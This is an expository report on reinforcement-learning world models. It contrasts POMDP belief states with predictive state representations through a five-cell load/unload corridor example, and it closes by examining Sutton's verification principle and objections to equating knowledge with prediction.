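# Observation-Grounded and Latent-State World Models in Reinforcement Learning

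## Background: states, observations, beliefs and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Many agents also learn a world model, a function that predicts some consequences of their actions, and use it to compare courses of action before trying any.

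An agent has access to the world only through observations, such as camera images or joint angles, so its designer must decide how its model represents the world. An observation-grounded model uses predictions that the agent can later check against its sensor readings. A latent-state model uses variables that no sensor reports. Some latent-state models treat these variables as hidden facts about the environment, while others give them no meaning and require only that they be useful for computing reward. The choice affects what the agent can pursue as well as the model's accuracy, because an agent can aim for one outcome over another only if its model distinguishes them.

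### The agent, the environment and the value of a state

At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back a reward $r_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The sequence of actions and observations up to now is the history $h_t$. A history grows without limit, so the agent compresses it into an agent state $z_t$, which it refreshes at every step from the old state, the action and the new observation:

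$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action based on the agent state, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the agent state from the world state, which is the actual condition of the environment. The two are easy to confuse because much of the theory starts from the special case where they are the same.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

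$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about twenty steps.

The special case is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which every observation reveals the world state $s$ completely. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The value function $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. For the best possible policy, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

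$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the largest sum any action can give of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The bracketed quantity is the action value $Q^{*}(s,a)$, and an agent that has $Q^{*}$ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. A Bellman update computes a better estimate of $V$ by putting the current estimate into the right-hand side. Value iteration, the textbook planning method, repeats this update until the estimates converge.

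### Hidden states and belief states

In most environments, the agent cannot observe the state directly. A robot can see a wall but not the room behind it, and two different places can look the same. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and the probability $O(o \mid s, a, s')$ of observing $o$ when action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to $s'$. The state still evolves as in an MDP, but the agent receives only the observations.

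The POMDP approach came from operations research. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) presented it to artificial-intelligence researchers as a formal basis for planning with a complete model of the environment. Their longer article, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), is still a common reference.

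Since the agent cannot know the state, the best it can do is to hold a probability for each one. The belief state $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid h)$ is the probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states, given the history. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid h, a)}$$

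The numerator adds up the probabilities of every way of arriving in $s'$ and producing the observation $o$. The denominator is the sum of these numerators over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to one.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic for optimal action, meaning that an agent that has it gains nothing from keeping the rest of the history. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, with a Bellman equation of its own:

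$$V^{*}(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V^{*}(b_{ao}) \Big]$$

Here $b_{ao}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. In principle this is a complete solution, but the space of beliefs is continuous, and Murphy calls computing the belief and the resulting policy "wildly intractable". The update also requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent does not have. In *Learning from Scarce Experience*, Peshkin and Shelton describe an agent that knows neither these distributions nor even the set of states. Because the agent lacks this knowledge, designers can disagree about what its state should be.

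The history, as defined above, contains no rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) defends this convention by arguing that rewards exist to rank behaviours and are not part of the environment in the way that states and observations are. Rewards are also often available during training but not afterwards. An agent that saw its rewards while acting could use them as extra observations to infer hidden states, which would change the problem.

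### What a state consists of, and what trains it

The agent state can take different forms. It can be a list of predictions, such as the probability of seeing a door after turning left. It can be a distribution over hidden variables, as the belief state is. It can also be an unconstrained vector whose individual numbers have no assigned meaning, such as the internal activations of a recurrent neural network (a network that feeds its own output back in at the next step).

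World models also differ in what they are trained to predict. Training can penalise errors in predicting the next observation, the reward and value, or the model's own next latent state, a variable inside the model that is not directly observed.

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. For example, an agent might have an unconstrained vector as its state and a decoder, a separate network that tries to reconstruct the observation from that vector. Murphy treats such a decoder as an optional part of the agent that supplies a useful training signal. The agent can act without it, so a designer can delete it after training. The model was trained on observations, but its state contains no predictions of observations that anyone could read off and check, so it is not obvious that the state should be called "grounded".

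Conversely, a POMDP model and a predictive state representation (a model whose state is a vector of predicted probabilities of future observations) can be fitted to the same record of actions and observations. As Baisero and Amato stress, they can even assign the same probability to every future observation sequence, although only the POMDP model has hidden states.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sorts about twenty published methods by a closely related scheme, which separates the properties a learned state should have from the means of learning it. In this scheme, the state in MuZero, a game-playing system, must support predictions of value and reward. TD-MPC, a planning method, also requires the latent state to predict the next latent state. Belief-based methods train the state to predict reward and the next state and to reconstruct the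 observation. The state is a learned vector in all these methods, but the training differs. The designs in the following sections differ in the properties they require of the state, in how they learn it, or in both.

### The corridor

The load/unload problem, a small test case from the POMDP literature, illustrates the differences. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013; first appeared at a conference in 1999) used an early version. The version here is the one Baisero and Amato analyse, from a source file Doug Aberdeen wrote in 2001.

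An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from the left. It has two actions, left and right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. The left end has an endless pile of goods, and the right end has a place to drop them. The agent can carry one load at a time. Picking up a load and putting one down each earn a reward of 1.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
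| Observation | loading | travel | travel | travel | unloading |
| Reward for a step taken with a load | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for a step taken without a load | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load, so there are ten hidden states, labeled L0 to L4 with a load and U0 to U4 without one. The agent gets a reward only when it steps out of U0 or L4. A step out of U0, in either direction, gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent with a load. A step out of L4 gives a reward of 1 and leaves it without one. The observations don't fully identify the state. The agent observes "travel" in six of the ten states, and it observes "loading" in cell 0 whether or not it has a load.

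The best behaviour is to walk back and forth between the ends forever, which earns a reward every four steps. With the task's discount factor of 0.95, the Bellman equation gives the states that yield a reward a value of $1/(1-0.95^4)$, or about 5.39, and the other values follow by discounting. In cell 1, an agent without a load is one step from such a state and has a value of 5.12, whereas an agent with a load must walk three steps the other way and has a value of 4.62. The two agents need opposite actions but receive the same observation, "travel".

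An agent without memory does badly here. If its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current observation, it must take the same action in all three middle cells. If that action is to go right, the agent collects at most two rewards, one for picking up and one for delivering, and then never leaves cells 3 and 4, where it earns nothing more. One bit of memory fixes this. Meuleau and colleagues represent a policy as a small graph in which each node holds an action and each observation selects the next node. For their version of the task, which gives a reward only on delivery, two nodes are enough for optimal behaviour. One node goes right until the agent sees "unloading", and the other goes left until it sees "loading".

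Baisero and Amato measured the difference in simulation, over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The policy that value iteration computed from the full POMDP averaged a discounted return of 4.5, and uniformly random actions averaged 1.2. The 4.5 falls short of 5.39 because each episode starts in a random one of the ten states, often some way from the next reward, and the agent does not know which state it started in.

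### One belief update by hand

An agent can use its belief state to work out whether it has a load. Before it acts, each of the ten states has probability 1/10. Suppose the agent steps left and observes "loading".

A left step ends in cell 0 from four states: L0, U0, L1 and U1. The observation therefore had probability 4/10. From L0 the agent bumps into the wall and keeps its load, from U0 it picks one up, and from L1 it walks in with one, so all three lead to L0. Only U1 leads to U0. The numerators in the update are 3/10 for L0 and 1/10 for U0, and dividing each by 4/10 gives

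$$b(\mathrm{L0}) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad b(\mathrm{U0}) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The agent now knows its cell and assigns probability 3/4 to carrying a load. Its expected reward for the next step is 1/4, the probability that it is in the rewarded state U0.

Next it steps right and observes "travel". From L0 this leads to L1, with the load it already had. From U0 it also leads to L1, because any step out of U0 picks up a load. All the probability arrives in one place:

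$$b(\mathrm{L1}) = \frac{\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}}{1} = 1.$$

Two actions and two observations have reduced ten possibilities to one. Neither observation depended on whether the agent had a load, but the order of events implies that it does, because an agent that has left the pile must be carrying something.

A different history can put the agent in the same cell without a load. Suppose it steps right and observes "unloading", then steps left three times and observes "travel" each time. The same arithmetic puts all the probability on U1. Both histories end with the observation "travel", and the same actions would produce the same observations from then on, because a load affects only the reward, not how the agent moves or what it sees.

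Murphy describes remembering a few recent observations as the simplest answer to partial observability, but it doesn't always work in the corridor. If the agent walks straight, its last four observations include the last end it visited. If it moves back and forth in the middle cells, no fixed number of observations is enough, and a longer corridor makes the problem worse. The belief state doesn't have this limit, because it keeps what the agent has inferred from past observations without storing the observations themselves.

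### The load flag and the lamp

The load flag is a single bit that records whether the agent has a load. It determines where the next reward is, and it never appears in an observation.

For the comparisons in later sections, this report adds a second bit to the published corridor task. Unlike the first bit, it is always visible and never matters. A lamp over the corridor alternates between on and off at every step, whatever the agent does. Each observation now has two parts, such as "travel, lamp on", so the ten hidden states become twenty and the three observations become six. The rewards, the best policy and all the values worked out above stay the same. Ni and colleagues similarly test their method on tasks with distractors, where observations include material irrelevant to the task.

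The load flag and the lamp each take one bit to store, so which one a model keeps depends on its design, not its capacity.

Ni and colleagues define three grades of adequacy for a state computed from the history, which the two bits illustrate. In the weakest grade, two histories may share a state only if every action has the same optimal value $Q^{*}$ after both. The state must include the load flag, since L1 and U1 differ in value, but it can omit the lamp. The middle grade is self-predictive: from the state and an action, one can compute the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. Computing the reward again requires the load flag. The state can still omit the lamp, because if the next state omits it too, one doesn't need the lamp to predict that state. The strongest grade is observation-predictive: from the state and an action, one can compute the expected reward and the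 probabilities of the next observation. This requires the state to include the lamp as well.

Ni and colleagues prove that each stronger grade implies the weaker ones, but that a weaker grade does not always imply a stronger one. For example, a state that omits the lamp can be self-predictive without being observation-predictive. All three grades retain the load flag because each includes reward or value in its definition. If the strongest grade left out reward, the observations alone would not require the state to separate L1 from U1. This is why some models that predict every observation perfectly cannot express the corridor's reward.

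## Predictive state representations

A predictive state representation (PSR) is a model of this kind, since it can predict every observation in the corridor without error but cannot express the reward. It represents state as a list of probabilities rather than with hidden states. Each is the probability of a particular observation if the agent takes certain actions, such as observing "loading" after a step to the left.

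*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed PSRs as an alternative to the two usual ways of building an agent's state. A POMDP's state can retain information from any point in the past, but it depends on a good model of the hidden dynamics, and the algorithms that learn such a model tend to work only when they start close to the right answer. A window of recent observations is easy to learn from, because the designer only has to count what followed what, but it loses older information, as it does in the corridor. A PSR updates its state at each step, as a POMDP does. Like a window, it is defined only by observable quantities, but they lie in the future instead of the past.

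The idea of describing a state by the results of experiments comes from work on deterministic finite automata. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Rivest and Schapire considered a robot exploring an unknown environment that it cannot reset. They defined a test as a sequence of actions followed by a yes-or-no sensation, and called two tests equivalent if they give the same result from every state. There can be far fewer classes of equivalent tests than states. In their example, the robot sees only the leftmost bit in a ring of $n$ bits and can rotate the ring or flip that bit. The ring has $2^n$ states but only $2n$ classes of tests, one for each bit and one for each bit's opposite. A robot that knows the current result of every test can update these results without any notion of a state, because after action $b$ the new result of test $t$ is the old result of "$b$, then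 $t$". Their program used this method to infer an automaton based on Rubik's Cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on a computer of the time.

*Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) covers random processes without actions. Each possible observation has its own matrix, and the model updates its state by multiplying it by the matrix for the latest observation. Littman and colleagues were the first to give a specific formulation that covers both randomness and actions.

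### Tests, rank and core tests

In a PSR, a test is a sequence of future actions and observations, $t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_k o_k$. It succeeds if the agent takes these actions and receives exactly these observations. Its probability after history $h$ is

$$p(t \mid h) = \Pr(o_1 \dots o_k \mid h, a_1 \dots a_k).$$

The probability of a test's observations is conditioned on its actions, so a test predicts what the environment would do if the agent took those actions, not how the agent will act.

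In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012; first published in 2004) derive the theory from an infinite table they call the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every history and a column for every test, and each entry is the probability of that test after that history. They regard the matrix as the environment itself, not a model of it, because it contains everything an agent could find out by acting and observing.

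The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is a finite number $k$, one can choose $k$ such columns. The tests at the head of them are the core tests $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and every other column is a weighted sum of theirs. So for every test $t$ there is a vector of weights $m_t$, the same for all histories, such that

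$$p(t \mid h) = p(h)^\top m_t,$$

where $p(h)$ is the vector of the core tests' probabilities after $h$. This vector is the state of the PSR. An agent that has it can compute the probability of any test of any length.

The update follows from the definition of conditional probability. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new probability of core test $q_i$ is

$$p(q_i \mid hao) = \frac{p(aoq_i \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)} = \frac{p(h)^\top m_{aoq_i}}{p(h)^\top m_{ao}}.$$

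The sequence $aoq_i$ (take $a$, see $o$, then run $q_i$) is itself a test, so its probability is a weighted sum of the predictions the agent already has. The model needs only a starting vector and the weights for these short tests.

### Five predictions for ten hidden states

The algorithm of Littman and colleagues computes core tests from a known POMDP. It gives each test an outcome vector, which lists the test's probability of success from each hidden state. It begins with the empty test, puts one action and observation in front of a test it has kept, and keeps the longer test only if its outcome vector is not a weighted sum of those of the tests already kept. It stops when no extension adds a new test. Baisero and Amato ran a variant of this search on the corridor without the lamp and found five core tests for the ten hidden states. Each entry below is the probability that the test succeeds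 from the given cell.

| Core test | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, "loading" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, "travel" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right, "unloading" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, "travel", left, "loading" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left, "travel", right, "travel" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is the predictive state of an agent that is certain of its cell. The state is $(1,1,0,1,0)$ in cell 0 and $(1,1,0,0,0)$ in cell 1. Only the fourth test distinguishes the two cells. An agent that steps right and then left from cell 0 ends at the pile, whereas from cell 1 it ends in cell 1, where it sees "travel".

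An agent that starts in a random cell begins with the average of the five columns, $p = (\tfrac25, \tfrac35, \tfrac25, \tfrac15, \tfrac25)$. Suppose it steps right and observes "travel". The update divides five weighted sums by the probability of that observation, $p_2$:

$$\frac{1}{p_2}\,\big(p_4,\; p_1,\; p_2 - p_1,\; 0,\; p_2 - p_4\big) = \big(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23\big).$$

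In the third entry, for example, the extended test "right, travel, right, unloading" succeeds only from cell 2. No core test succeeds only from cell 2, but "right, travel" succeeds from cells 0, 1 and 2, and "left, loading" from cells 0 and 1, so subtracting the second probability from the first gives the probability of being in cell 2. The new vector is the average of the columns for cells 1, 2 and 3, the cells where the agent can now be.

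The table has one column per cell because Baisero and Amato's full version, which has a column for each of the ten hidden states, contains every column twice. L0 has the same outcomes as U0, L1 the same as U1, and so on. The two histories traced earlier to cell 1, one with a load and one without, therefore both give the predictive state $(1,1,0,0,0)$, although they require opposite moves. Likewise, after a single step left to "loading", the predictive state is $(1,1,0,1,0)$, which does not include the belief state's probability of 3/4 for a load.

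Choosing different tests would not help. The load affects only the reward, so every test of any length has the same probability with or without a load. A PSR therefore discards whatever the history reveals about the load, and its state cannot determine the reward.

### The lamp

The PSR's state must include the lamp. Once the lamp is part of every observation, "left, loading" is no longer a complete test. It splits into "left, loading with the lamp on" and "left, loading with the lamp off", and only one of the two can succeed at any given moment. The other four core tests split in the same way, and all ten resulting columns are independent, so the rank, and with it the size of the state, doubles from five to ten. The load flag still doesn't increase the size of the state.

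Littman and colleagues expected that in environments made of several separate parts, the size of a linear PSR would grow with the sum of the parts' sizes, whereas the number of POMDP states grows with their product. The lamp is a separate part, but the linear PSR here also grows with the product. This is because the chance of seeing "loading" and the lamp on together is the product of two probabilities, which no weighted sum of separate predictions can give. A model that could multiply predictions would need only six numbers, five for the cell and one for the lamp.

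Singh and colleagues describe a more extreme case, Rivest and Schapire's ring of bits. A POMDP for a ring of $k$ bits needs $2^k$ states and a linear PSR needs $2^k$ core tests, but a PSR with nonlinear formulas needs only $k+1$ core tests.

### Processes that no finite hidden-state model can produce

A linear PSR needs at most as many core tests as the smallest POMDP for the same environment has hidden states. Each row of the system-dynamics matrix corresponds to a history, and equals the belief state after that history multiplied by the table of outcome vectors. The table has one row per hidden state, so the rank of the matrix, which is the number of core tests needed, cannot exceed the number of hidden states. In the corridor, the rank is half the number of hidden states.

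The reverse does not hold. Jaeger's probability clock is a process that a model with a three-number state describes exactly, but that no finite hidden Markov model (a POMDP without a choice of actions) can produce. The process emits two symbols, *a* and *b*. Each *a* turns the state vector by one radian around a fixed axis and shrinks it by half, and each *b* returns it to its starting direction. During a run of *a*'s, the probability of another *a* therefore rises and falls, completing a cycle about every six steps. The cycle never repeats exactly because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn.

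The proof that no finite hidden Markov model can do this is geometric. With $n$ hidden states, the possible belief states lie inside a shape with at most $n$ corners, and every observation must map the shape into itself. A shape that stays inside itself under repeated turns of one radian must be round, so it cannot have finitely many corners. If the angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, a hidden Markov model exists, but it can need arbitrarily many states, while Jaeger's model still needs three numbers.

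Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to negative weights, which a PSR allows and a POMDP does not, because a POMDP's parameters are probabilities. In the corridor's update, for example, $p_1$ has a weight of $-1$ in the difference $p_2 - p_1$.

Because of this freedom, Jaeger's conditions give no general procedure for checking whether a given set of matrices will always produce valid probabilities. *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reports that Mingjie Zhao found rotation angles for which the starting vector in Jaeger's own example from the 2000 article leads to negative "probabilities". The published angle of one radian works, and a different starting vector fixes the others, but the flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade even though other researchers often cited the example.

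### Why data cannot choose between hidden states

Different POMDPs can produce the same distribution of observations. For example, a sequence of fair coin flips can be modelled with one hidden state that emits heads or tails with equal probability. It can also be modelled with two hidden states, one that always emits heads and one that always emits tails, where the state is chosen at random with equal probability at every step. The randomness is in the sensor in the first model and in the world in the second, but no amount of data can distinguish them. Both models have the same PSR, which has rank one because the probability of each test is the same after every history.

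In the corridor, likewise, a POMDP with five states, one for each cell, predicts every observation as well as the ten-state version does. So does a POMDP with twenty states that also records whether the agent has ever visited the right end. Fitting a POMDP to a record of actions and observations therefore gives no reason to include the load flag. The ten-state model contains it because a person who knew the task added it. Observations alone give no grounds for including the flag in any kind of model, so its absence is not peculiar to PSRs.

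Jaeger showed that two of his models with the smallest possible number of dimensions describe the same process if and only if an invertible linear map that preserves the sum of a vector's components turns one into the other. The data therefore determine the number of dimensions and all the predictions, but not the coordinates. The coordinates of a PSR are not unique either, since an environment has infinitely many sets of core tests. But choosing another set of core tests only replaces some checkable predictions with others, while choosing another set of hidden states changes what the model implies about the world.

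### Are PSRs easier to learn?

Singh and colleagues argued that learning a PSR should be easier than learning a POMDP, and less likely to get stuck at a poor solution, because a PSR's parameters concern only observable quantities and so might be estimated by counting. Littman and colleagues had been more cautious, calling it an open question whether something like counting would work once actions are involved.

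For processes without actions, Jaeger's algorithm learns a model by counting how often certain short sequences occur in the data, both on their own and with each possible symbol inserted in the middle. It arranges the counts in matrices, then inverts one matrix and multiplies the others by the result to get the model. It makes one pass through the data instead of repeatedly improving an initial guess. Its estimates converge to the true model as the data grow if the designer chooses the right number of dimensions and suitable sequences to count.

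With little data, the algorithm can learn a model that gives invalid probabilities. In Jaeger's example, it learns a model with a two-number state from a string of twenty symbols. When this model is run from its starting vector and the process emits *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, it assigns a probability of about 1.11 to the next symbol being *a* and about −0.11 to it being *b*. A hidden Markov model fitted to the same string might be poor, but it would never give a probability above one.

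Actions make the problem harder, because the agent can count how often a test succeeds only if it has tried the test's actions. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, presented the first learning algorithm for PSRs in 2003, two years after the original proposal. Jaeger had extended his counting method to processes with actions by using tests that all share one sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues later proved that some environments have no model of this form. The corridor is one of them. If the shared sequence begins with a step left, cells 0 and 1 give identical results, because the agent is in cell 0 after that step. If it begins with a step right, cells 3 and 4 give identical results.

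A learner without a POMDP to start from must also find the core tests, a task known as the discovery problem. In the corridor, the one-step tests have rank three and do not separate cell 0 from cell 1 or cell 3 from cell 4, so a learner that used only these tests would miss two of the five dimensions. In a longer corridor, telling the middle cells apart takes tests long enough to reach an end. The number of possible tests grows quickly with test length. The corridor has 216 possible three-step tests, or 1,728 with the lamp. An agent that chooses at random between two actions also tries any given sequence of $k$ actions only once in $2^k$ attempts on average.

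Spectral learning avoids having to choose core tests. The learner estimates how often each of many histories occurs together with each of many tests and puts the estimates in a large matrix. It then applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions in which the matrix varies most. It keeps the strongest directions and treats the rest as noise. The learner's state is a set of weighted mixtures of predictions. The method needs no starting guess and cannot get stuck at a poor solution. However, a dimension of the environment that shows up only faintly in the data looks like noise, and the matrix inversion later in the procedure magnifies any error in it.

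Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, in *Closing the learning-planning loop with predictive state representations* (2011), used a spectral algorithm to learn a PSR for a simulated robot with a camera, and the robot planned successfully with the learned model. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond tiny examples, but not that it would work in the corridor, because the method assumes that the reward is a linear function of the predictive state, as Baisero and Amato point out.

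Some limits on learning apply to every representation. Rivest and Schapire review results showing that, if certain cryptographic functions are secure, learning a finite automaton from a fixed record of its behaviour is intractable whatever form the learner's model takes. They conclude that a learner has to be able to experiment. Even with experiments, learning can take too long. If a door opens only after the right sequence of $n$ left and right steps, and nothing visible changes before that, the agent may need $2^n$ attempts, whether its model is a POMDP or a PSR.

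Guarantees of efficient learning therefore require an assumption that rules out such environments. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the environment. One of these properties is how clearly the core predictions distinguish different situations, and the bound becomes useless as this measure approaches zero.

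### Why recurrent networks remained the usual choice

Most agents that need memory today use a recurrent neural network or a similar learned summary of the history rather than a PSR. The limits of the theory above explain much of this. It assumes a finite set of observations, but almost every camera image is new, so counting fails unless someone first designs features that group images together. A linear PSR can also need exponentially many numbers where a nonlinear model needs few, as with the ring of bits, and neural networks are nonlinear. Poor local solutions, the main argument against learning hidden states, turned out to be less of a problem for large networks with plenty of data than for small POMDPs.

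Later work combined the two approaches. In *Predictive State Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Downey, Hefny and colleagues initialized a recurrent network with a method related to spectral learning, then refined it by gradient training. Other networks develop similar representations without this initialization. For example, transformers trained only to predict the next symbol can come to encode belief states.

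A more basic difficulty for control is that a PSR must predict every predictable detail of its observations, even those irrelevant to the task. A camera image contains thousands of details like the lamp. A recurrent network trained on reward can ignore them, and its training encourages it to keep the load flag. However, it lacks the property that made PSRs attractive, because no one can check the numbers in its state against observations.

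## Sutton's verification principle

If no one can check the numbers in an agent's state, the agent cannot check them either. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the original PSR proposal, considers this a serious defect in any AI system. He explained why in two short essays dated 14 and 15 November 2001. The later one, *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), states the principle that an AI system cannot build up knowledge, or keep it correct, beyond what the system is able to check on its own.

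### Who keeps the knowledge correct

*What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (Sutton, 2001), an essay from the same week, imagines a capable system with a large amount of knowledge, such as how to move around, what a bagel looks like and that people have feet. The system combines this knowledge in ways nobody planned. Some of the knowledge will inevitably be wrong, and either people or the system must find and fix the errors. If people do it, the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. A very large system therefore has to correct itself, and to do that it must be able to tell without help when something it knows is wrong.

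Early chess programs show what happens when a program cannot verify its own knowledge. Programmers wrote rules for which moves to make in which kinds of position, but there were many kinds of position and the rules interacted in unexpected ways, so the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched ahead soon overtook them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rated each move by searching through the positions it could lead to, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions where its search stopped with a function that people had tuned. It had no way to find errors in that function.

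TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, improved its own scoring function through temporal-difference learning. This method adjusts a program's estimate of the outcome at one position toward its estimate a move later, or toward the actual result at the end of the game.

Both programs took the effects of moves as given. This is harmless in a game with fixed rules, but Sutton pointed out that most actions have uncertain and changing effects. For example, someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office may not find her there. Hand-built knowledge bases are even more limited. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense as database entries, could store the statement that birds have wings but could not check whether it was true.

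Sutton uses "verify" for two different activities here. Deep Blue's search is a calculation, so it cannot reveal errors in the rules or scores it relies on. TD-Gammon also compared its estimates with the results of games, and knowledge about the world needs this kind of check against events.

### The book on the table

Verifying even a simple statement takes many predictions. In the companion essay, Sutton (2001) uses the example "there is a book on the table". To verify it, an agent needs predictions about what it will see and feel if it picks the book up. If it points its camera at the table, it should receive a certain kind of image. If it moves its hand to the right place, its touch sensors should register an edge, and if it grips and lifts, it should feel a weight. Each prediction depends on a routine for looking, reaching or gripping that works even if there is a cup in the way. These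 predictions cover only a small part of what people mean by the sentence.

An agent can plan without the details of sensing and acting, but it needs them to check its knowledge. For example, it can plan a trip to the lunchroom if it knows that the lunchroom is one floor down. To check that this is true, it also needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and recognizing the lunchroom on arrival.

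Connecting knowledge to sensors does not by itself make it verifiable. Sutton observed that robots of the time could recognize a doorway in a camera image and act on it, but a robot that failed to get through did not use the failure to correct its recognition of doorways. It would repeat the mistake until a person intervened. An agent that can try to sit on things and measure whether it succeeded can use the results to improve its own recognition of things to sit on.

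In the corridor, "the pile is at the left end" becomes "if I walk left until I see 'loading', it will take at most four steps". A PSR needs four tests to express this, one for each possible number of steps. Sutton had described a more compact form in a March 2000 note, *Mind Is About Conditional Predictions*. His predictions depend on the current state, a policy and an event that ends the wait. In one of his examples, a bus will certainly come within the hour. Giving each ten-minute interval a one-in-six chance loses this certainty, because an agent that treated the intervals as independent would calculate a chance of about one in three that no bus comes.

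### Maintenance, learning and meaning

Sutton's writings combine three claims that need separate arguments. One is a practical claim about maintenance, that knowledge only people can correct will not grow beyond what people can oversee. Another is that an agent can learn anything it can state as a prediction, because it observes the outcomes as it acts. Later work on general value functions developed algorithms for this kind of learning.

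The claim about meaning is much stronger. In his talk slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton puts it as "to know is to predict experience". On this view, even a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower is a fact about what an agent would sense if it behaved in certain ways. He argues that because agents get information about the world only through their sensors and affect it only through their actions, they know the world only through experience, so everything they know is a fact about their experience.

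The last step does not follow. A doctor detects a fever with a thermometer, but her knowledge is about the patient. Likewise, an agent with the ten-state POMDP of the corridor updates its belief from observations alone and can test the model's predictions against later observations, but its belief is about where it is and whether it has a load. An agent could therefore learn and maintain its knowledge as Sutton wants without that knowledge being about experience. The meaning claim requires the further premise that a statement has no content beyond the experiences that would confirm or refute it. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held a view of this kind, and most philosophers have since given it up.

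The converse does hold, since an agent can use experience to test and learn any knowledge about experience. Sutton himself separates the claims when he answers the objection that some knowledge is built in. He agrees that some is, but calls this irrelevant because his point concerns what knowledge is about, not where it comes from.

A more modest version, which a designer could accept without any theory of meaning, is to build in only distinctions the agent can check. This would exclude the hidden "heads" and "tails" states of the coin-flip example.

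This policy would keep the load flag, because Sutton counts reward as part of sensation. In any cell but the first, "I have a load" can be restated as the prediction "if I walk right until I see 'unloading' and then take one more step, I will get a reward of 1". Checking this prediction uses up the load, and it works only while the agent still receives rewards, which may stop when training ends.

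### Objections to equating knowledge with prediction

Statements about the past are a problem for the principle. Defenders usually reply that past events leave traces, so a statement about dinosaurs predicts what people will find if they dig, but some events leave none. Once the agent in the corridor is back in the middle cells, whether it has ever visited the right end may make no difference to its future observations or rewards. The statement that it has been there is still true or false, although it predicts nothing. A defender can say that no decision depends on the statement, which justifies not storing the fact but doesn't show that the statement is meaningless.

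Sutton raised the subject of other minds in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. He said that what his hosts were thinking mattered to him and that no synthetic data could supply it. A predictive account would treat the belief that someone is annoyed as an expectation of curt answers and a short meeting. People do test their guesses about each other this way. But the account doesn't allow for someone who is annoyed and hides it perfectly.

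Conditional predictions let the principle cover places the agent has never visited. For example, an agent that has never left Edmonton can predict what it would see if it went to Paris. The agent can verify this prediction in the sense that a trip would settle it. That is enough for the meaning claim, but the maintenance claim requires someone to make the trip, or an error will remain. The more remote facts one admits because the agent could check them in principle, the less reason there is to trust that they are correct. Most agents would check such facts by reading or asking, which is also experience, but it tests what people say about Paris.

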